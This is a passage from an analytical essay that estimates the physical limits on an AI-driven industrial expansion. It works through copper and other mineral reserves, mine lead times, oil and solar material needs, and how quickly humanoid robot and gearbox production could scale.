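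Solar panels with batteries avoid both queues. A data centre that runs day and night on sunlight needs roughly 16 hours of storage. The world installed about 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, according to Fulghum and colleagues, enough to supply

250 GWh / 16 hours ≈ 16 GW

through the night. That is about as much power as data centres added that year, although most of those batteries went to other uses. Battery installations grew by 46%, a doubling time of 22 months, and costs fell by 45%. A site that relied on them would still need a backup for cloudy weeks, such as gas generators that rarely run.

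Robots would help most in factories. Utility Dive reports that GE Vernova has raised its turbine output by adding hundreds of workers and machines. Skilled workers still wind the coils of large transformers largely by hand. Robots could fill such jobs without years of training, though the factories would also need more machine tools, copper and special steel. Robots would save less time on building sites. Even if they put up the Heidenheim wind turbines in one month instead of four, the wait for the turbines to arrive would still be nine months.

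## Metals, minerals and fuels: reserves, ore quality and new mines

Transformers, turbines and power lines all contain copper, so doubling the power supply every year or two would require far more of it. The Earth's crust holds more copper than anyone could use, but most of it is spread thinly through ordinary rock. Growth depends on how much copper is in deposits worth mining and how soon new mines can open.

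### Reserves, resources and mine output

Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably now. Resources also include deposits that might become profitable later. The US Geological Survey (USGS) report *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* separates identified resources, for which geologists have specific evidence, from undiscovered ones, which they only expect to exist. Mine output is the number of tonnes mines produce in a year.

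*Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) estimates that mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025 and that reserves are 980 million tonnes. The last USGS assessment estimated that, as of 2015, identified resources were 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered resources were another 3.5 billion.

How long these amounts would last depends on growth. If output starts at P tonnes a year and grows at a continuous rate g, miners will have extracted R tonnes after

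t = ln(1 + gR/P) / g years.

Doubling every two years means g = 0.35.

| Copper still in the ground | Million tonnes | Years at constant output | Years if output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 980 | 43 | 8 |
| Identified resources | 1,500 | 65 | 9 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources | 5,000 | 217 | 12.5 |

Supply could last longer than the 43 years in the top row, because reserves can grow. In 1970, world reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 3.5 times as large as in 1970. USGS describes reserves as a "working inventory". Drilling costs money, so companies explore only as much ore as they expect to need. Resources are a better guide to how much is in the ground, though that estimate has also grown, from 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970 to 5 billion.

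If output doubles every two years, five times as much copper lasts only four and a half years longer. Today's reserves would still be enough to reach ten times today's output, which would take 6.6 years and use about 600 million tonnes. Staying at that level would be harder, because at 230 million tonnes a year the rest of the identified copper would last about four years, and the undiscovered copper about 15 more.

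### Falling ore grade

An ore's grade is the share of it that is metal. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that the average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from roughly 2% in 1900 to roughly 0.5% today. A tonne of copper therefore took about 50 tonnes of ore in 1900 and takes about 200 today. At a grade of 0.25%, it would take 400.

As ore gets poorer, miners have to blast, haul and grind more rock for each tonne of metal, and the energy and machinery they need rise roughly in proportion. Poorer ores often need finer grinding, which makes the increase steeper. Smelting a tonne of copper takes the same energy and machinery as before, because mills turn both rich and poor ores into a concentrate of about 30% copper before smelting.

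Below a grade of about 0.1%, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals instead of forming grains of their own. Grinding can't free them, so a processing plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically, using perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium are abundant enough to have no such barrier.

Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, and that a larger economy needs proportionally more. An economy twice today's size would then have to mine another 800 million tonnes. That would push the poorest ore in use down to 0.37% copper, and each tonne of copper from it would take 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. For an economy five times as large, the factor is 2, and for one ten times as large it is 3.3. In a tenfold economy, the factor for nickel is somewhat higher, at 4, because so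 little of it lies in rich deposits, while the factor for iron and aluminium is only 1.4.

The tenfold figure for copper is doubtful. Going from 800 million tonnes to 8 billion would require miners to extract another 7.2 billion, well above the 5 billion that USGS expects to exist in usable deposits. Binder thinks his method probably fails at that point. An economy ten times as large would have to use less copper per unit of output.

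### How much costlier mining slows growth

Binder then tested how much the whole economy's growth would slow if deposits were worse. He started from a growth rate of 0.79 a year, which assumes that robots do the work and plants run day and night, and multiplied the capital that each branch of mining needs by 2, 5, 10 and 20. The table gives the resulting growth rates, with doubling times in months in brackets.

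| Branch of mining | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 (11) | 0.78 (11) | 0.77 (11) | 0.75 (11) |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 (11) | 0.75 (11) | 0.71 (12) | 0.64 (13) |
| Coal | 0.78 (11) | 0.77 (11) | 0.75 (11) | 0.71 (12) |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 (11) | 0.58 (14) | 0.41 (20) | 0.23 (36) |
| All mining together | 0.70 (12) | 0.50 (17) | 0.32 (26) | 0.17 (50) |

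Metals have little effect on growth because mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital. With the increases Binder considers realistic for the first several doublings, metal mining lowers growth by about 0.02 a year. Oil and gas have a much larger effect because they use far more capital than any other branch.

### Oil in a fourfold economy

Unlike copper, which stays in use for decades, oil is used up when it is burned. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took about 500 billion barrels of oil, a third of the 1,572 billion that companies had extracted by 2024. He bases this on investment's share of world output, about 25%, and on the energy needed to make capital goods, which is 1.5 to 2 times the average per dollar of output. Multiplying those figures gives 38 to 50%, so his estimate of a third is low, though some of the equipment made with that oil has since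 worn out and is no longer part of the capital stock.

An economy four times as large would need three more capital stocks of the same size, and

3 × 500 billion = 1,500 billion barrels,

which is all the oil that Binder thinks companies can still recover with current technology. Nothing would be left for transport, heating or chemicals while the building went on. Even a doubling would take 700 billion to 1,000 billion barrels once those uses are included.

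Natural gas would last longer than oil because people have used only 16% of it, compared with 51% of the oil. Geology begins to limit the gas supply when the economy is eight to ten times today's size. Coal is even more plentiful, and companies already turn both coal and gas into liquid fuel, but Binder considers burning coal on that scale catastrophic for the climate.

His estimate assumes today's methods, so limited oil supplies would not stop an economy that ran its lorries and furnaces on electricity. But switching to solar power would slow growth. Even if oil and gas needed five times as much capital as they do now, Binder's economy would grow at 0.58 a year, compared with 0.45 for solar power with four-hour batteries at 2030 costs. A government that cared only about growing fast would therefore keep burning fuel well after it had become expensive to extract.

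### Materials for a very large solar build-out

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lists how much of each element his thin-film solar system would need. The last column below shows the system size that would use up today's reserves, calculated by dividing reserves by the need per terawatt. For comparison, the world now uses about 20 TW of energy in all forms.

| Element | Need at 100 TW (million tonnes) | Need at 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at (TW) |
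|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 60 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 95 | 1,600 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 | 3,200 |
| Zinc | 2.1 | 21 | 240 | 11,400 |

Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the light-absorbing layer, run short after fewer than two doublings of today's energy use. Tin and nickel run short after nearly five doublings. Binder expects engineers to find a caesium-free version of the layer, and suggests extracting iodine from seawater at a higher cost.

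Iodine looks like a bigger obstacle than he allows. A tenfold rise in energy use, to 200 TW, would take about 18 million tonnes of it, and the world produces a little over 30,000 tonnes a year. Seawater contains about 0.06 grams per tonne, so extracting that much would mean processing some 300,000 cubic kilometres of it, several times the annual flow of all the world's rivers. The film also lasts only about a year, so its owners would have to recycle the iodine from old film. If iodine ran short, they could use silicon panels, which need none but take far longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

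The metals are less of a problem at that scale. 200 TW would require copper equal to about eight years of present mine output and nickel equal to about 14 years, both well within reserves. But building the system in three years would require opening new mines first.

### How long a new mine takes

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), a study for the data company S&P Global, finds that mines take an average of 16 years to go from discovery to production. The average is 14 years for the 203 operating mines and, on current estimates, nearly 30 years for 29 projects that have completed feasibility studies but not yet opened. The IEA's figure for copper is about 17 years, according to *Acid test* (2026), an article on the agency's latest minerals outlook.

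Lead times seem to be getting longer. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, calculates that mines opened between 2020 and 2024 took 17.8 years, nearly three times as long as those opened in the 1990s. The sample may exaggerate the rise, because the 2026 study covers only deposits discovered since 1990, and any that became mines in the 1990s must have taken under ten years. But another S&P Global study, which included older discoveries, found an average of 12.7 years for mines opened from 2005 to 2009, so at least part of the increase is real.

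Most of the time needed to open a mine passes before construction starts. An older IEA analysis of mines that opened in the 2010s found that exploration and feasibility studies took about twelve years, construction planning about two, and construction between two and three. Companies seek permits and financing during these same years, so those steps have no separate totals.

Automation could speed up exploration considerably. Geologists have to choose where to drill, take samples and work out the size and shape of the deposit. Robot drills could run day and night, and AI could analyse the samples as they arrived. Companies are now doing less grassroots exploration, the riskiest kind, which searches for entirely new deposits. S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts it at a record low of 21%.

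Permits are much harder to speed up because they depend on public consent. AI could write an environmental study in days, but people might still oppose the mine. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona lies under land that Native American tribes consider sacred. Its owners had hoped to open a mine there by 2030, 35 years after the deposit's discovery, but Manalo reports that it may not open until the mid-2030s. In Ecuador, the government licensed the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked the licence four months later, after protests over a nearby water source.

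National averages also suggest that rules and politics account for much of the wait for new mines. A mine in the United States takes almost 29 years on average, according to S&P Global (2024), which includes projects not yet operating. The Deep Dive's *US, Canada Among The Slowest In Mine Development Timelines, New Report Shows* gives 10 to 15 years for Ghana, Laos and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and attributes much of the American delay to lawsuits and overlapping federal and state rules.

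Financing also delays new mines. Manalo finds that the gap between finishing feasibility studies and starting construction has lengthened. Like turbine makers, mine owners hesitate to build for a boom that may be short. Robots would make mines cheaper to build and run, but owners would still need to believe demand will last before they invest.

Robots would help most directly at the construction stage, though there is a limit to how fast crews can dig the shafts of a deep mine. Even present construction times would not slow growth much. In an economy growing at rate g, having capital wait L years before it produces anything is equivalent to needing e^(gL) times as much capital. If a mine takes 2.6 years to build, its equipment waits about 1.3 years on average, and at Binder's growth rate of 0.79 per year the factor is e^(0.79 × 1.3) ≈ 2.8. In his table, nearly tripling the capital needed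 for metal mining would hardly change the doubling time.

Binder's test leaves out the years before construction because they tie up little capital, but those years still delay production. If copper output doubled every two years, miners would use up today's identified resources in nine years, while a deposit discovered today would take about 16 years to become a mine. Growth in the first decade would therefore have to come from known deposits, many of which still need permits or finance.

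### Substitution and recycling

Binder expects high prices to make manufacturers use less of a scarce metal or replace it. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness but is a third as dense, so an aluminium cable carrying the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. Flanagan adds that copper can be replaced by plastic in water pipes and by optical fibre in telecommunications.

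Replacing copper with aluminium would take manageable amounts of metal and electricity. If aluminium replaced all 23 million tonnes of copper mined each year, at half the weight, smelters would have to make an extra 11.5 million tonnes a year. At 15 megawatt-hours a tonne, that would take about 170 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly half a percent of the world's electricity.

Some substitutes also need scarce materials. High-performance optical fibre needs germanium, which has few substitutes. Refiners obtain it mainly as a by-product of zinc and coal, and the IEA notes that by-product supply responds weakly to price. A zinc miner won't double output just because germanium has become expensive, though an economy that needed germanium badly enough could process zinc ore just for its germanium.

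The IEA (2026) expects recycling to supply close to 20% of key energy minerals by 2040, up from around 10% today. But recycling would help less the faster the economy grew, because scrap comes from old products. If copper stays in use for 20 years and the amount in use doubles every two years, the copper being scrapped entered use when that amount was about a thousandth as large.

One reader objected that Binder had not considered gold and silver, and calculated that extracting today's output of both from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. This is plausible, since ordinary rock contains about four parts of gold per billion. Producing a year's gold would mean processing roughly 800 billion tonnes of rock, hundreds of times what gold miners process now. Binder's test doesn't cover this case because it stops at 20 times the capital.

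The economy could avoid a shortage of gold. Most gold goes into jewellery, coins and bars, and electronics makers use only about 300 tonnes a year. People already own more than 200,000 tonnes, enough to supply electronics makers for about nine years even if their use doubled every year. Silver is a greater concern because industry uses more than half of the supply, including in the contacts on silicon solar panels. Copper can replace silver in these contacts, but that would increase demand for copper.

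### Two recent tests: lithium and copper

Lithium shows how fast mining can expand. World output reached 290,000 tonnes in 2025, compared with 6,100 tonnes outside the United States in 1994, a doubling every five or six years for three decades. Demand has recently grown by about 25% a year, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), fast enough to double in about three years. Producers expanded too fast, and oversupply pushed prices down. Lithium companies cut investment by around 40% in 2025, and prices then more than doubled as demand caught up. But lithium output is only about an eightieth of copper's by weight.

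Copper has responded much more slowly. Accidents and other disruptions cut mine supply by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, over 6% of the world total, according to *Acid test*. *RANKED* (2026), an article on the largest copper mines, reports that prices rose 40% that year and reached a record $14,500 a tonne in January 2026. Yet mines produced about 23 million tonnes in 2025, the same as in 2024. A mudflow halved the year's output at the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, which is not expected to recover fully until 2028.

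China had built so many copper smelters that they were competing for too little ore, and the standard fee for processing it fell to zero for 2026. Buyers still had enough refined copper overall, since consumption rose 3.7% in 2025, with scrap making up part of the supply.

One year is too short to judge how miners respond to a high price, but there are signs that they are responding. Copper companies raised investment by 8% in 2025, and new projects narrowed the IEA's projected 2035 shortfall from about 30% to 25%. The projection compares planned mines with expected needs, so higher prices could still close the gap through new projects or substitution. But the IEA expects copper demand to grow by only a little over 25% by 2040, about 1.5% a year. If miners struggle to plan for that growth, they could not double output every two years with present lead times. Manufacturers in a fast-growing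 economy would have to start replacing copper with aluminium years before most of the new mines opened.

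## How fast robot production can rise

Even with enough copper, power and factory buildings, an automated economy would be short of workers until it had built enough robots. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If each robot did the work of three people by running day and night, it would take about 12 million robots to replace 1% of the world's labour force.

### What sets throughput

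A factory's yearly output depends on floor space, equipment, trained staff and parts, and the scarcest of these sets the limit. A plant with room to build 10,000 robots a year, machines for 8,000, staff for 6,000 and gearboxes for 3,000 can make only 3,000. Adding floor space would not raise output. Doubling the supply of gearboxes would raise it to 6,000, and any further increase would require more staff as well as more gearboxes.

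### Robot output in 2025

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It starts with what factories make now.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
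| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid robot production continued on its current trend, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this projection very speculative, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers now sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600.

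### How wars have sped up production

Demand for robots would jump if they could replace manual workers cheaply. To see how industry responds to such a jump, Denain and Rivière compare the growth of six products before and after a war created urgent demand. A growth factor of 2 means that output doubled each year. The last column converts the growth factor after demand rose into a doubling time.

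| Product | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
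| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same range to robots gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. The upper figure of 16 months is too short for arms, because their output now grows by a factor of about 1.09 a year, and 1.09 × 1.4 = 1.53 gives a doubling time of about 20 months.

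There is no obvious reason why a shock should multiply growth by the same factor in fast-growing and slow-growing industries. The growth rates reached after the shock may be a better guide, and the four wartime programmes of the 1940s doubled output every 5 to 13 months. But these are all products that governments managed to make in quantity, and a list that included failures would show slower growth. Wartime governments could also order car makers to build tanks. Even so, American synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. However, a machine that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in the table, so manufacturers would have more money and more reason to solve each shortage.

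### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière therefore estimate that building a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, though 10 to 12 months is more typical there. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting a car plant is quicker, at six to 10 months. Drone makers depend less on such factories, and Ukrainian workshops increased output before anyone had built large factories.

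Tesla has since converted part of its car plant in Fremont, California, in about the predicted time. Early in 2026, Musk announced that the company would stop making two car models there and use the space for its Optimus humanoid. On 21 October, Tesla reported that the first production-quality robots had come off the line, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But a factory can make its first robots well before it reaches full output. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the line is designed for a million robots a year and that Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate.

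To estimate the floor space needed, Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a factory of 70,000 square feet owned by the American company Agility Robotics. Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year there. They assume it will manage 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the figure for car plants. Ten million humanoids a year would then need

10,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet,

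about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate assumes that the same space will produce at least 12 times as many.

Staffing those 20 factories looks manageable. Based on battery and car plants, Denain and Rivière estimate that the factories would need 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, which would scale up to nearly 800,000 workers for ten million robots. Even that is a small number for a global industry, and most of the jobs need little specialized training.

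### The gearbox limit

Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so a robot needs a gearbox, also called a reducer, at each major joint to trade speed for force. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 gearboxes. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly production of each part by the number that one fairly simple humanoid needs.

| Part | Humanoids a year that present supply would allow |
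|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes, for thighs and other joints that carry weight | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave gearboxes, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

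Factories make about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year and a humanoid needs six, so

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal gearboxes set the same limit of about 500,000 humanoids, since 2 million are made and each humanoid needs four. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. The practical limit is lower because industrial arms and other machines also need these gearboxes. Cameras, bearings and batteries, by contrast, are plentiful enough for far more robots than manufacturers now make.

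Better hands would lower the limit. Denain and Rivière say that hands as complex as Tesla's could at least triple the number of gearboxes per robot. Their simple humanoid has 22, of which 12 are strain-wave. If tripling the total added 44 more strain-wave gearboxes, present supply would be enough for only

12,000,000 / 56 ≈ 214,000 robots a year.

Fingers also need much smaller gearboxes than other joints, and existing production lines might not be able to make them. Tesla's executives describe the hand as the hardest part of Optimus, which has about 10,000 parts in all, according to 易. Warehouse work may not need such hands, since simple grippers can do some precise tasks when good software controls them.

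Gearbox production can grow much faster than chip production, because gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, based on suppliers' present plans. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand jumps. Spread over three years, that increase would mean multiplying output by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, which is within the range of the 1940s programmes.

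### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Applying the wartime multipliers for three years gives 10 million to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Allowing for factories and parts lowers these numbers, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

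| Type | Clearly achievable (a year) | Plausible | Only if nearly everything goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

These are yearly rates at the end of 2030, so fewer robots would be in service than the rates suggest. The estimates also assume that human managers run the expansion without help from highly capable AI.

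If factories were making 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, output would then have to double about every 11 months to meet Musk's forecast of a billion by September 2036, even if no robots wore out. That is close to the pace of the 1940s programmes, but growth would start from a far larger base and have to last nearly six years.

Market forecasts are lower still. The research firm IDC (2026) expects shipments to pass 510,000 a year by 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that another firm, Omdia, thinks they could exceed a million a year by the early 2030s. Both firms forecast sales, whereas Denain and Rivière ask what factories could make if demand were almost unlimited.

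### Production so far in 2026

Four counts of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two:

- TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100.
- Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted just over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.
- IDC's figure is almost 25,000, as reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).
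- A Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. It did not disclose how it counted them.

Counterpoint's series is the most useful for measuring growth because it also covers the third quarter, when makers shipped more than 16,000 robots. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) puts the total for the first nine months at over 38,000. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Counterpoint's figure of 16,000 for 2025. That is a doubling time of just under seven months, so the fast trend has nearly held for another year. The industry is also on course for the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière expect by the end of 2027.

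American companies have contributed little so far. Binder notes that Tesla had promised ten thousand robots for 2025, but according to Fortune, Tesla and its rival Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer that year. Tesla gave no production numbers when it announced the start of the Fremont line.

Industrial robots, most of them arms bolted to the floor, are far more numerous, but installations are growing slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11%, and now have 5 million in use, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. China installed 354,000 of the new robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year through 2029.

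### What buyers use humanoids for

Most humanoids do little productive work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19% served or guided the public. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. By comparison, factories installed an average of around 300,000 industrial robots every six months in 2025.

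TechNode reports that more than 70% of humanoids went to industrial and commercial uses. The two accounts may be partly consistent, since renting a robot out to dance at events is a commercial use. Industry's share seems to be rising, and the Chinese company AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines for electronics and car parts. But DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public spaces accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

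Some makers can also build more robots than they sell. 廖 reports that the Chinese company UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and could make more than 6,000 a year by December. These figures exaggerate the gap because UBTECH had less capacity earlier in the year. Unitree, another Chinese maker, built 5,716 humanoids and booked sales of 5,215; some of the rest were awaiting customers' approval. Li (2026) concludes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production has exceeded proven demand.

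Selling robots for shows still helps the industry prepare to make useful ones, because it pays for assembly lines and gearbox factories. But if buyers lose interest before robots can do useful work, suppliers will have reason to stop expanding, just as turbine makers did when electricity demand was flat.

### Whether AI could run the machines

In the fifth part of his series, Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run machines, learning to use an unfamiliar one much as a person does, passably within hours and proficiently within months. Skilled trades also depend on know-how that workers can't easily put into words, but so do many desk jobs, and one AI could copy what it learned to all the others.

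Large AI models respond too slowly when a part slips. Newer robots therefore use a large model to choose actions and a small, fast one to control motion. Grasping an object takes only a second or two, so developers can have robots practise it a huge number of times, with many arms or in simulation.

Binder expects such an AI to make existing industrial arms much more useful. Setting up an arm for a task now costs several times as much as the arm, and engineers also have to prevent rare errors. An arm that repeats a task every ten seconds and succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about nine times a day, and someone has to fix each failure. An AI that could recognize and correct the failures would let factories automate many tasks that are too variable today.

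Some machines already work reliably outside fixed cells, which gives his view some support. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten American cities, mines use self-driving lorries, and Amazon has over a million mobile robots in its warehouses. These machines mostly move things or people. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) show a similar pattern, with transport and logistics accounting for 117,000 of the almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025.

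Robots are less reliable at work with the hands, though they are improving fast. In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of tasks that he thought robots could not yet do. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then published a harder list, which no robot had completed when Binder wrote. Demonstrations are weak evidence of how often a robot fails.

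Binder's claim is about an AI that can do all remote work, and he notes that today's models can't, so the weak record of present humanoids does not refute it. He also points out that a person has loaded a dishwasher by controlling a humanoid remotely, so the robot's body is capable of that task.

But remote control shows that a body can make a movement, not that it can keep making it for years. According to 易, Musk told investors in October that Optimus still has problems with mechanical reliability, service life and AI. Binder considers making sturdier bodies ordinary engineering, which companies could do during the several years it would take to make enough robots anyway. He guesses that a few percent of tasks are beyond today's machines, mainly handling floppy materials and working by feel where nobody can see, and that people could do those in the meantime.

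### How cost falls with experience

The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles. If the first Q₀ units brought the cost to C₀, then at a learning rate of 20% the cost after Q units is

C = C₀ × 0.8^(log₂(Q/Q₀)).

A thousandfold rise in cumulative production is about ten doublings, and 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so cost falls to about a tenth.

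Todd uses this rule in *How quickly could robots scale up?* to estimate the future cost of humanoids. He assumes that cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, because solar panels achieved that rate and estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40%. Starting from $100,000 per robot, he gets $10,000 after production has risen a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. The same growth would leave the cost at about three-fifths of its starting level if the rate were 5%, but at less than a hundredth if it were 40%.

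Todd's calculation uses annual production, although the rule applies to cumulative production, but the difference is small for humanoids. If output had been quadrupling each year, factories had made roughly 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. If annual output then doubled every year for ten years, rising about a thousandfold, cumulative production would rise about 1,500-fold and the cost would fall to $9,400. If the same rise in annual output took one year, cumulative production would rise about 750-fold and the cost would fall to $11,900.

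The correction matters more for a mature product. Suppose yearly output of industrial robots rose tenfold over three years. Applied to annual production, the rule would predict a 52% fall in cost. But because factories already have 5 million robots, cumulative production would only triple, so the cost would fall by 30%, or by less if the total includes robots already scrapped.

Todd goes further and suggests that robots might eventually cost $1,000, because they contain about a tenth of the material in a car. He doubles this to $2,000 in case precise parts remain expensive. The comparison with cars is a weak basis for a forecast, since much of a gearbox's cost comes from cutting and grinding the metal. His estimate for a $10,000 robot is more useful. If it worked continuously for three years, it would cost

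$10,000 / 26,280 hours ≈ $0.38 an hour.

Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add about three cents, for a total of around 80 cents an hour before computing costs. If the robot lasted only one year, its purchase price alone would come to $1.14 an hour. That is still far below wages in rich countries, but factories would have to make three times as many robots to keep the same number in service.

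Current revenues are consistent with Todd's starting price. UBTECH's sales come to about $114,000 per full-size humanoid, including services. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 at nearly $300 million, or at most $31,000 for each of the 9,700 humanoids it shipped. Many of AgiBot's robots are small models for performances, so its lower revenue per robot doesn't show that costs have already fallen by that much.

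A learning curve describes what happened to other products, and it can fail in several ways:

- Some parts are already cheap because other industries use them in huge numbers. If such parts made up $20,000 of a $100,000 robot and their cost stayed the same, a thousandfold rise in production would bring the total down only to about $28,600.
- A shortage can raise prices even while experience grows. Solar panels stopped getting cheaper for several years in the mid-2000s because makers ran short of purified silicon. Gearboxes could have the same effect on robots.
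- The product may change. A robot with better hands needs more parts, and its makers have less experience of building them.
- Rules and one-off designs can outweigh experience. American nuclear reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them.

Todd also estimates that the world's car factories could be converted to make roughly a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps within five years. The factories produce about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms, while a humanoid weighs about 80. He assumes that the conversion is 50% efficient.

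Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. The same car plants would have room to assemble about 80 million humanoids a year at the number of robots per square foot that Denain and Rivière assume. A billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary gearboxes, 2,000 times present output. One of Todd's readers objects that car factories depend on whole regions of suppliers and that robot joints need much finer work than cars do, and expects the expansion to take 20 years. Todd acknowledges that a particular part could become the bottleneck, and that without car factories, doubling output every year would take 17 years to get from 10,000 robots to a billion.

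### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out how robots could help make more robots, though they expect this to speed up production after the first few waves. Industrial arms already do some of this work. Tesla and Figure plan production lines where robots would help, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

A simple model shows why this feedback starts small. Suppose human workers make a robots a year, and each robot in service adds r more a year by working somewhere in the supply chain. After t years, the number of robots is

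N = (a/r) × (e^(rt) − 1).

The table uses a = 1 million and r = 0.5. At that value of r, robots working without human help would double in number every 1.4 years.

| Years | Robots if only people build them | Robots if robots help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1.3 million |
| 3 | 3 million | 7 million |
| 5 | 5 million | 22 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 295 million |

Even the modest first-year gain is optimistic, because it assumes that every robot works on making more robots, and early robots would have other uses. 易 reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and produce training data. Many other customers would also pay more for a robot than a gearbox maker could.

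The supply of parts, rather than labour, limits robot production at first. A factory waiting for gearboxes gains little from extra labour on its assembly line. Robots could run a gear plant's machines at night, which might raise output by half if the plant now works two shifts, but the plant can make that gain only once. To raise output further, it needs more grinding machines, and their makers need more steel, castings and motors.

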